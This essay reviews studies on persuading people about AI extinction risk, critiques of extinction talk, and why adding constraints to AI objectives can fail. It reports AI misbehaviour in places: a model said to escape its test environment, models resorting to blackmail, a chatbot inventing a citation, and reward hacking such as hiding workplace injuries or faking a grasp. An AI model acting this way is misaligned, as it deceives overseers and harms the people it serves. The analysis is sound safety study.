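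Some of the smaller polls listed counterarguments below each argument, and this reversed the result. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The polls were small, and people were not randomly assigned to see the counterarguments, but a gap of 21 to 7 is unlikely to be chance. The counterarguments were short and had no replies. For instance, AI Impacts objected to the argument about competent agents that AI systems might not end up with harmful goals. Readers may have weighed this point, or taken the mere existence of an objection as a sign that the argument was weak. One reader of the results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

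### The Harvard event

The audience at Harvard in March 2026 did hear replies to objections. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

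Kestin and Soares asked people to estimate the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

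| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates. Kestin and Soares conclude that an event like this is most likely to shift the views of newcomers, and the table supports this for this audience. But the size of the shift depends partly on the scale. People chose one of seven ranges, and moving one range near the middle counted as 20 points. The nine people with little familiarity who moved up did so by about 20 points on average, or roughly one range.

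These newcomers were also far from sceptical. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 per cent of those surveyed agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk before the event began. People at every level of familiarity started with similar estimates, so the typical newcomer thought disaster about as likely as not. The event therefore shows that people who are worried but know little can become more worried, but it gives almost no evidence about how a programmer who thinks the whole idea is silly would respond.

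Social pressure may also have influenced the answers. People answered the same questions again just after an hour of discussion built around one conclusion. The survey was anonymous, which reduces this pressure, but respondents can still give the answer that seems expected. About half of the 180 people present did not complete both surveys, and those who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in the second one. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the paper that evaluated the event. The paper states most of these limits.

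The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, which may have skewed the answers. Someone who learned a lot from the talk might well decide that they had known only "a little" beforehand, while someone who was unimpressed might feel they had heard it all before. That would produce some of the pattern in the table even if both had known the same amount when they arrived.

The experts' results are harder to interpret, because only two of the ten changed their views. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the objections, especially the one about language models. The experts may also have learned nothing new from an introductory talk. People who already know an argument have taken it into account, so newcomers should change their views more than experts whether the argument is good or bad.

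### News clips and three-minute texts

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of existential risks, tested news articles and videos on 500 Americans and Dutch people. It ran ten surveys of 50 people each, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Before and after the material, participants ranked the events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the probability that AI would cause it. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did.

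The study also reports that awareness increased in 40 per cent of participants on average, and in 64 per cent for the most effective item. It counted an increase if a participant ranked AI higher the second time or mentioned it for the first time. Participants who ranked it lower were counted as showing no effect, so random changes could only raise the figure. Anyone who has just watched a video about AI is also likely to think of AI when asked what might end the world. The average probability estimate is the better measure, because participants who lower their estimates reduce it. But the study had no comparison group, so part of the 6.8-point rise may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

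Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, found a larger effect with less material. A hundred Americans each read one of four texts, for an average of three minutes. Seventy-nine per cent said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about as many said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

Wilson did not ask about concern beforehand, so these figures rely entirely on participants' own accounts of how their concern had changed. They had just read a text about danger, which makes it somewhat hard to reply that the text made no difference. Twenty of the participants were friends and family who had been hearing about AI risk from Wilson for months, and the rest came from Prolific.

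The pilot's conclusion that the texts had a "moderate" effect on concern is also mistaken. It is based on a Cohen's f of 0.228, but in this kind of analysis Cohen's f measures how much the groups differ from one another. The value therefore describes the differences between the four texts, which were not statistically significant, and does not measure how much the texts changed people's concern.

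A story about people gradually losing control scored highest, with 1.88 on Wilson's scale of increased concern. The lowest score, 1.24, went to an explanation of how AI systems interpret goals literally and pursue instrumental ones, which is central to the misalignment argument. Wilson had expected this explanation to work because it had often seemed to persuade friends who objected that AI was only a machine without desires, but those friends, unlike the readers, could ask questions. With 25 readers per text, the gap could easily be chance. If it is real, a story raises concern more effectively than the reasoning behind it, at least in three minutes.

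### Trials with a comparison group

A comparison group answers the same questions without seeing the persuasive material, so any change in its answers must come from something else, such as boredom, second thoughts or a misplaced slider. Few experiments on AI risk include a comparison group, and those that do suggest that some opinions are much easier to change than others.

Hou and colleagues compared a group that read alarming articles with four groups that read neutral ones. The 97 people in the alarming group read eight pages of extracts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's research on models that resort to blackmail. On a five-point scale, their opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40, while the neutral groups' opinions rose by between 0.05 and 0.13, so the alarming articles made a difference of about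 half a point.

Hou and colleagues call the effect of these articles on views about loss of control inconclusive, perhaps because the survey used different statements on this subject before and after the reading. The earlier statements were mild, such as that people may come to rely too much on AI for important decisions. The later ones included the claim that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. Agreement fell in every group, presumably because the later statements were harder to accept. It fell by 0.14 in the group that read the alarming articles, by 0.29 and 0.41 in the two groups that read neutral texts about language models, and by around 0.7 in the groups that read about recommendation systems. The alarming articles may therefore have made people more worried about control than they would otherwise have been, but Hou and colleagues did not test this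 comparison because they analysed the change only within the alarming group.

A larger experiment on a different worry, job loss, changed people's views much less. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that in March 2024 researchers randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to a group given no date. The shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but hardly changed their estimates of when jobs would be lost or which policies they supported. The researchers called beliefs about automation "stubborn".

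Most people already have opinions about jobs, which could explain the small effect. Extinction is less familiar, and estimates of its likelihood may be easier to change. In another experiment, 1,200 Americans read messages about existential risk from AI that appealed to fear, to hope or to both. Compared with a control group, the appeal to fear raised people's perception of the risk most. The appeal to hope raised it less but increased support for regulation more, partly because it made people think regulation would work. If the tone of a message affects how risky people think AI is, some of the change in other experiments probably comes from tone too.

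### Material that people like

Several projects have asked which material an audience prefers, which doesn't show whether the material persuaded them. In 2022 Vael Gates, who had interviewed the 97 AI researchers, and Collin Burns gave introductory readings and talks on AI safety to 28 randomly chosen researchers who had published at three leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each item, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

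The researchers preferred technical material written by and for machine learning researchers. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who works in the field, ranked first. Joe Carlsmith's philosophical report ranked last, just behind an essay by Ajeya Cotra, although both are favourites among people who already worry about AI. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophy, speculation and the emphasis on fear.

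Researchers' preference for Steinhardt's series does not establish that technical papers would persuade engineers. The series says little about alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers may have liked it because they had to believe less to agree with it. Gates and Burns did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind, so a good article on an unrelated topic could have won. The readings also differed in author, length and content, which makes it hard to tell which difference mattered. Researchers may have trusted Steinhardt as one of their own. Giving two groups the same essay under different names would be a simple way to test this. A talk by Gates shared second place, which might reflect politeness to the person running the survey, though participants criticised it freely.

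Campaigners have found that messages about extinction don't appeal to the general public either. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They showed people four of 18 messages at a time and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked higher, so people aren't put off by every catastrophic threat.

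This method ranks messages against each other, so a message about extinction could make people much more worried and still rank below one about their children. Each theme had only three messages, and one unpopular sentence about an AI therapist was enough to lower the result for the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute extinction's low ranking to people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty with dangers outside their experience. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey tested neither.

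Engagious reports that one argument for safety rules appealed to both liberals and conservatives in its focus groups. The argument began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and ended with future catastrophes. Participants turned a dial as they listened to record their reactions from moment to moment. As with the reading test, a favorable reaction doesn't show that participants changed their beliefs.

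### How large the effects are and how long they last

| Study | People | Comparison group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, main poll | 500 | A decoy argument | Average probability up 1.3 points |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | None | Average probability up 6 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 | None | Average probability up 6.8 points |
| Wilson | 100 | None | 79% said they were more concerned |
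| Hou and colleagues, alarming articles | 97 | Readers of neutral articles | Opinion of AI's effect on society down 0.4 on a five-point scale |
| UC Merced | 2,440 | People given no date | Slightly more anxiety about jobs, policy views almost unchanged |

The studies that found the biggest changes had no comparison group, which is a reason to distrust their results. But they also used richer material. AI Impacts showed people a few sentences of argument, while the Existential Risk Observatory used professional journalism and the Harvard audience heard a practised speaker for an hour. These probably differ in how much they persuade people. The three probability questions also differed in wording and time frame, so a one-point change in one study is not exactly comparable to a one-point change in another.

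Even if the larger figures are right, the effect is modest. After watching or reading the news items, the average participant put the chance of extinction at about one in five, up from about one in seven. Averages can also hide how many people who had dismissed the danger began to take it seriously, which is what matters most for newcomers. A rise of seven percentage points could mean that everyone became slightly more worried or that a few people changed their minds completely.

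People with settled views may change their minds even less. Field found no statistically significant change when AI experts read short passages on the subject. In a much longer exercise, forecasters who doubted the risk worked with forecasters who feared it to find out why they disagreed. The median sceptic's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

There is little evidence on how long these effects last. AI Impacts, Wilson, Kestin and Soares and the Existential Risk Observatory all took their final measurements right after participants saw the material. The Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist, but it did not follow up with its own participants. Long conversations may have more lasting effects. In Gates's follow-up months later, half of the interviewees reported a lasting effect, though not necessarily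 towards more worry.

Research on other subjects shows how to do better. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes an experiment on attitudes to immigration in which one group watched a video of a human advocate, two groups talked to a chatbot and a fourth watched an unrelated video. The researchers questioned participants immediately afterwards and again five weeks later. Studies of AI risk could easily copy this design. A follow-up would be especially useful because AI is so often in the news, but researchers would need a comparison group to separate the effect of a talk from that of alarming headlines that came after it.

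### Understanding or deference

If a participant's probability estimate rises by 20 points and stays there, researchers can't tell from the number alone why it rose. The participant may have understood how training can produce a system with harmful goals, or may simply have noticed that a serious person is frightened.

Deferring to experts can be reasonable. Most people accept that smoking causes cancer without being able to explain how, and a newcomer who hears that Hinton is worried has learned something relevant. But deference is a fragile basis for belief, because the next expert may say the opposite. It also gives people no way to judge a proposed solution, so someone who fears AI because Hinton does may still think one more rule would make it safe.

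Much of the material in these experiments mixes arguments with appeals to authority. The alarming articles in Hou's study included Hinton's warning. One of Wilson's texts was mostly a list of worried experts. When readers discussed why a CNN video had done so well in the Existential Risk Observatory's study, one credited Stephen Hawking's reputation, another credited the author James Barrat's smooth delivery, and neither credited the argument itself.

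The experiments also did little to check understanding. AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood the argument, but people are poor judges of their own understanding. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a reading test, but passing it shows only that participants had read the articles, not that they could follow each step of an argument about training or answer an objection to it.

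A conversation could help people understand an argument better than a fixed text, because it can address their own objections. Samin (2025), in *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, describes a chatbot built to do this. Twenty-four users rated how much it changed their minds on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was 4.46. Users who leave a rating are unlikely to be typical, and at least one of the zeros came from someone who already agreed. The chatbot also made things up. One tester reported that it attributed a percentage and a quotation to a real paper that contained neither, and anyone convinced by the invented figure would still have counted as a success. Samin replied that such lapses were rare and that most conversations were about the arguments themselves.

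False claims can be persuasive too. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) measured people's belief in a conspiracy theory on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after they talked to an AI system that argued for it, and found that the system could convince them. A rise in belief after a conversation is therefore no evidence that the belief is true or that the person reasoned well. The same applies to a fall, so sceptics get little support from the people who lowered their estimates after AI Impacts showed them counterarguments.

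Researchers who study conspiracy beliefs have begun to test the parts of persuasion separately, and the same method would suit AI risk. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system tries to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. One version has to persuade without evidence or rational argument, and another has to inform people without trying to persuade them. Another group chats with the system about something irrelevant, such as whether cats are better than dogs, to show how much beliefs would have changed anyway. For the misalignment argument, one group could read the four steps without any famous names, and another could read warnings from named famous people without the steps.

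Participants would then need a task they can't complete by deferring to others. Researchers could describe an unfamiliar system, such as one that a hospital rewards for short waiting times, and ask what might go wrong and whether a particular rule would prevent it. They could also give some people a version of the argument with a step missing. Anyone who followed the reasoning should find that version less convincing than the complete one, just as being told that AI will write songs should not have changed the views of AI Impacts' participants.

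## The objection that extinction talk is a distraction or a sales pitch

Some newcomers reject the misalignment argument because they distrust the people who make it. The politics students called extinction talk a distraction, suspected companies of using it to escape blame, and doubted that company leaders believed it. These claims are separate and need separate evidence. For example, extinction talk could draw attention from other problems even if every AI company opposed it, and a company could exploit a danger its leaders sincerely feared.

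### Attention to present harms

The fullest case for the distraction claim comes from AI ethicists, who focus on harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) sets out their argument that people who worry about extinction are better organised, recruit more students and have placed sympathisers in influential jobs. The ethicists say this leads regulators, academics and funders to spend their limited time on a speculative danger, while minority groups bear most of the harm from systems already in use.

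Some critics also faced consequences for raising those harms. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team, co-wrote a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models, including bias and energy use. Leach (2026) recounts in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that Google then ousted her.

The journal *Nature* sided with the critics in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

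In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction talk makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' material would differ in content but not in tone.

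Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower ratings of present harms, and in the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms rose slightly.

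The second experiment did suggest some distraction, as readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They repeated the measure in the third experiment, with 4,800 people, and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the third experiment makes a real fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Participants also still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

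Five headlines are far less exposure than months of news. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another, but a front page or a grant budget has a fixed size. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the result as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

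### Newspapers, budgets and parliaments

Press coverage of AI describes existential risks less often than most other kinds of harm. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to list the harms described in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks came first of six categories, legal and rights-related risks second, and existential risks fifth. Environmental risks, which AI ethics researchers often complain are neglected, came last.

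Media coverage did become more alarmed after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of warnings rose as much as threefold and journalists referred more often to "AI risks" without specifying any. Such vague alarm probably does little to help people harmed by a biased hiring system, and it doesn't explain the misalignment argument.

The critics are right that work on existential risk has rich backers. Thorstad notes that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, received over $600 million. But it is much less clear that this money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics, since many of the donors give because they fear extinction. In August 2023, a few months after that spring's extinction warnings, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased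 AI. Its 2021 grant was $0.57 million over five years. This is only one funder and one recipient, but it counts against the idea that the warnings immediately cut off support for such work.

Lawmakers have also kept addressing present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute and so is not neutral in this dispute, though anyone can check these examples. But the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety concentrated on extreme risks, and a House of Lords committee later warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact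 prevent cultural imposition*.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, found that job displacement and lost income made up 53 per cent of what members said about threats. This shows that parliaments do discuss a present concern, but because the study covered only debates about work, it can't show how much time talk of extinction takes from other subjects.

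Some trade-offs surely exist. Removing biased and toxic material from training data may help with present harms and do little to prevent extinction, so a regulator with a small staff might have to choose between the two. Extinction talk could also do harm even if it takes no time away from present problems. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) that money pouring into opposing camps has polarised the field, so that politicians either embrace "AI safety" or push back against it, and civil rights suffer.

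### Campaigners who would rather talk about jobs

Some people who fear extinction have concluded that talking about it doesn't work. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote their paper for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, with Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand regulation. They ask which message would produce that demand, not whether the misalignment argument is sound.

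Besides the test in which extinction messages ranked last, the researchers used Google search data and a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even around major events such as the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. In the survey, 60 per cent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs.

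The paper reports a weakness in the case for talking about jobs. People in focus groups cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that search data are volatile. They say they have not tested another of their explanations, which is that people find rapid AI progress unrealistic because they underestimate exponential growth.

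A British trial supports their main conclusion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in March 2026 the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction 14. But extinction messages may work better on politicians. According to the same essay, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used them to win the public support of more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

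Believing an argument is different from being willing to act on it. Someone can find the misalignment argument convincing and still sign a petition about a local data centre first, because the petition might succeed.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by harm to children or workers will require safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that politicians might stop at parental controls. If campaigners follow this advice, fear of extinction will lead them to put money and effort into reducing present harms, the opposite of what the critics predict. A critic could still object that these campaigners treat present harms as a means to something else and may lose interest in them later.

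### What companies gain

Bristow and colleagues list several ways in which extinction talk benefits AI companies, whether or not anyone intends it to. It makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff. It encourages regulators to rely on company experts, and to write rules that burden smaller competitors or cover only future systems. It also lets the companies put off awkward questions about copyright and surveillance.

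The blame-shifting version of this objection is about language. Leach quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who calls "AI" a marketing term that helps companies dodge accountability by making software sound like "autonomous thinking entities" instead of tools that people built. The students made the same point with their joke about Ford and its "rogue cars".

Company representatives have had a large say in policy. Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. But *Examining Popular Arguments* observes that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, also dominated policy debates, usually by playing dangers down. A company that tells voters its product might kill them risks inviting regulation. The paper also finds no evidence that extinction talk caused the boom in AI investment,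 which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply.

Much of the industry now spends money fighting extinction talk. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes political funding groups, backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump, that accuse "doomers" of obstructing American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, blames doomers for consumers' poor opinion of the technology, and if he is right, extinction talk hurts sales.

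This makes the claim implausible for the industry as a whole, but it may still fit particular companies. Anthropic's reputation depends partly on taking safety more seriously than its rivals do, so warnings about AI may help it even if they hurt the others. Critics can also point to OpenAI, whose head signed the 2023 statement on extinction and which now backs opponents of stricter rules. They would expect this from a firm that wants to look responsible without accepting limits.

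The misalignment argument is a poor excuse for a faulty product, because it attributes the damage to people's choices about objectives, training and access. A company that had publicly warned of such damage would find it harder to claim ignorance. The phrase "rogue AI" shifts blame only if listeners take it to mean that nobody was responsible.

### Whether anyone who believed it would build it

The sincerity objection applies the sensible rule of judging people by what they do. If an engineer said a bridge had a one-in-five chance of collapsing and then drove their family across it, we would doubt they meant it. The heads of several AI companies have warned of extinction and continued to build more powerful systems.

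Competition can explain this behaviour without dishonesty. Suppose a firm puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if its rivals build advanced AI without it, and at 21 per cent if it joins them. Staying out would reduce the risk by only one percentage point, and the firm would give up its profits and influence. If it considers itself more careful than its rivals, it may even believe that joining makes everyone safer. Each rival can reason the same way, so they may all build advanced AI even though they would all prefer that nobody did.

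This reasoning is also very convenient for anyone who hopes to get rich from AI. Its main premise is that rivals will build the technology anyway, but the firm may be partly responsible for that, since each new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. The argument therefore shows that someone could believe in the danger and still build the technology, but it doesn't show that any particular executive believes in it.

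Several kinds of behaviour would count against an executive's sincerity:

- lobbying against binding rules that would restrain rivals equally
- refusing outside inspection
- preventing employees from reporting dangers
- continuing at full speed after rivals had verifiably stopped

According to *Examining Popular Arguments*, whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from raising safety risks with the authorities. If the complaint is true, it is evidence of the third kind. Under the competition argument, we would expect a sincere executive to call for the leading companies to slow down together, as Amodei did in September, but it is easy to propose an agreement that may never happen.

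People who gave up jobs at AI companies are more convincing witnesses. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer, quit Anthropic in 2022 to study how AI systems might evade human control. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's article, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denies that campaigners are raising the alarm to help AI companies, but he sees a real risk that many campaigners are "too cozy" with those companies.

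### Distrust as a guide

Even if all three claims were true, AI systems could still be misaligned and dangerous, because none of the argument's four steps depends on who profits from the conclusion. A locksmith may talk about burglary to sell locks, but that motive doesn't change the burglary rate.

The distraction claim partly depends on whether the misalignment argument is right. Time spent on extinction risk is wasted if the chance of extinction is negligible, but if the chance is several per cent, ignoring it would be the more serious mistake, even if addressing it took some resources from other work. Bristow and colleagues identify the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the root disagreements behind the dispute over resources.

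However, someone who can't check the argument can reasonably ask who is making it. A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when there was no danger. If a company would warn of extinction in either case, a listener learns nothing from the warning and should keep the view they had before hearing it. They should treat the warning as a sign of safety only if they have some reason to think that companies give such warnings more often when the danger is not real.

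A better response is to look for speakers with different interests. Many academics with no AI product to sell signed the 2023 statement, although donors who fear extinction fund some academic work on the subject. Sceptics have interests too. Nick Clegg argued that current problems deserve our full attention while he was in charge of global affairs at Meta, which would have to obey any strict rules on future systems.

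## Whether "just add a constraint" answers the argument

A warning can be correct even if the person giving it profits from it, so a sceptic also needs an objection to the argument itself. One of the simplest is that if a system does harm because its objective leaves something out, its makers can add what is missing. *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, a forum question from 2011, attributes this view to many people and gives Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics as an example. The idea comes naturally to anyone who thinks programmers script everything an AI does, but it doesn't depend on that belief, because a company that trains a system with rewards can also add a penalty.

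### Why it is a reasonable reply

Engineers make most machines safe by adding requirements. A microwave oven has a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the door, and nobody had to define safe cooking to design it. When a new fault turns up, engineers add another requirement, and over the decades this has made cars, lifts and aircraft much safer.

AI researchers fix faults in the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems surprising the people who built them. In one, researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp objects, using the choices of people who watched video clips and picked the better attempt. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

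Reinforcement learning, however, searches by trial and error for whatever scores well, which may be a way around the new rule, whereas nothing in a microwave oven searches for ways to run with the door open.

### A warehouse with a penalty for injuries

Suppose a company trains a system to run a warehouse. The system earns 10 points for each parcel shipped and loses 100 for each recorded injury. At a safe pace, it ships 50 parcels a day, nobody gets hurt, and it scores 500. At a fast pace, it ships 80 parcels, two workers get hurt, and it scores 800 − 200 = 600. Training will therefore favour the fast pace.

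The obvious remedy is a bigger penalty, but it only works for injuries that are recorded. Any penalty above 150 points per recorded injury makes the safe pace win. At 200, for example, the fast pace scores only 400. In another version of the fast pace, the same two workers get hurt and nobody records it, so the penalty doesn't apply.

| Penalty per recorded injury | Safe pace, no injuries | Fast pace, two injuries recorded | Fast pace, two injuries unrecorded |
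|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 600 | 800 |
| 200 | 500 | 400 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 500 | −1,200 | 800 |

The last column never changes because the penalty applies to the record, not the injury. Raising the penalty also increases the gain from hiding injuries. The unrecorded version scores 200 points more than the honestly recorded one when the penalty is 100, and 2,000 more when it is 1,000.

The system can hide injuries without understanding that it is doing so. Training might happen to produce a rota that gives the heaviest work to agency staff, whose injuries are recorded by another firm. That rota would score well, and training would reinforce it.

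A defender of the constraint could fairly reply that the company should keep better records. If half of all injuries are recorded whatever the system does, the fast pace incurs one penalty a day on average, and any penalty above 300 makes the safe pace better. A large penalty can therefore make up for incomplete records as long as the system can't influence them. If it can, a larger penalty gives it more reason to do so. Lowering the share of injuries recorded from 50 to 40 per cent would gain the system 60 points a day at a penalty of 300, and 600 points at a penalty of 3,000.

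The company could also ban the fast pace instead of constraining injuries. This is a better constraint because parcels per hour are easy to count and hard to fake. But the system could still raise its score with longer shifts, which also injure people, and the ban would rule out any safe way of working fast.

A constraint holds up against this kind of search only if it matches what its writers meant and someone can measure whether the system has broken it. The constraints together also have to cover everything else people would mind losing.

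### Goodhart's law

The trouble with the injury record is an instance of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, which *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. In an ordinary warehouse, recorded injuries rise and fall with real ones. Once a score depends on the record, anything that lowers recorded injuries without preventing real ones can improve the score.

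The same paper studies this effect mathematically and finds it in a wide range of simulated environments. Training on a proxy usually improves the true objective at first. Past a certain point, further training still improves the proxy but makes the true result worse. A developer who tested the warehouse system early could therefore see actual injuries fall and conclude that the penalty worked.

Developers often can't avoid proxies. Dharna and colleagues give the example of *NetHack*, a difficult computer game in which the player must bring an amulet back from the bottom of a dungeon. AI agents succeed so rarely that rewarding success alone teaches them nothing, so researchers usually reward the game's score, which also counts monsters killed and gold collected. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters over and over.

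Researchers call this kind of behaviour specification gaming, or reward hacking. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down. A fuller specification would also require the red block to be the right way up and lined up with the top of the blue one. Krakovna and colleagues accept that these additions would help, but point out that it is easy to miss one.

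They also argue that mistakes of this kind matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate trick that a weaker one would miss. This complicates any plan to build up a reliable set of constraints over time. A set may have worked for years only because no system was good enough to get round it.

### Side effects and conflicting rules

Even a perfectly measured constraint covers only what its author thought of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls this problem "negative side effects". A designer who specifies one task and ignores the rest of the environment has in effect told the system that the rest doesn't matter. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says that complex environments contain so many kinds of "vases" that nobody is likely to write a penalty for each one.

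The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the stronger claim in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective mentions only some of the things it can affect will often push the others to extreme values. This happens because changes to those other things don't count towards its score. If a warehouse system earns 10 points for each parcel shipped and nothing for fire safety, then propping open the fire doors to ship one more parcel a week raises its score, however much it adds to the danger.

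People are bad at noticing what they have left out of a request. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes someone using a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building. The machine could satisfy the wish by blowing up the building, which would get her out but kill her. The person doesn't think to forbid this because people don't normally consider plans they would find appalling. A human rescuer wouldn't consider it either, so a request that is safe to give a person can be unsafe to give a machine that searches through every plan.

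A general rule against side effects is hard to use in place of a list of constraints, because nearly every useful action changes something else. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) gives the example of a robot that can't pay for coffee because it is allowed to change only the supply of coffee. Researchers have made some progress on this problem, for example by training agents to avoid changes they can't undo.

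Adding rules also creates conflicts between them. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports that very safe self-driving cars go too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. A researcher described getting stuck in San Francisco behind one that had followed its rule about moving objects and stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

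The warehouse has the same problem. Suppose that even the safe pace carries a one-in-50 chance each day of a recorded injury. A penalty of 100 then subtracts an average of two points a day. A penalty of 25,000 subtracts 500, which is everything the parcels earn, and with any higher penalty the best plan is to ship nothing. An absolute rule hides the decision the company still has to make about how much risk of injury to accept for a given number of parcels.

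### Prohibitions and loopholes

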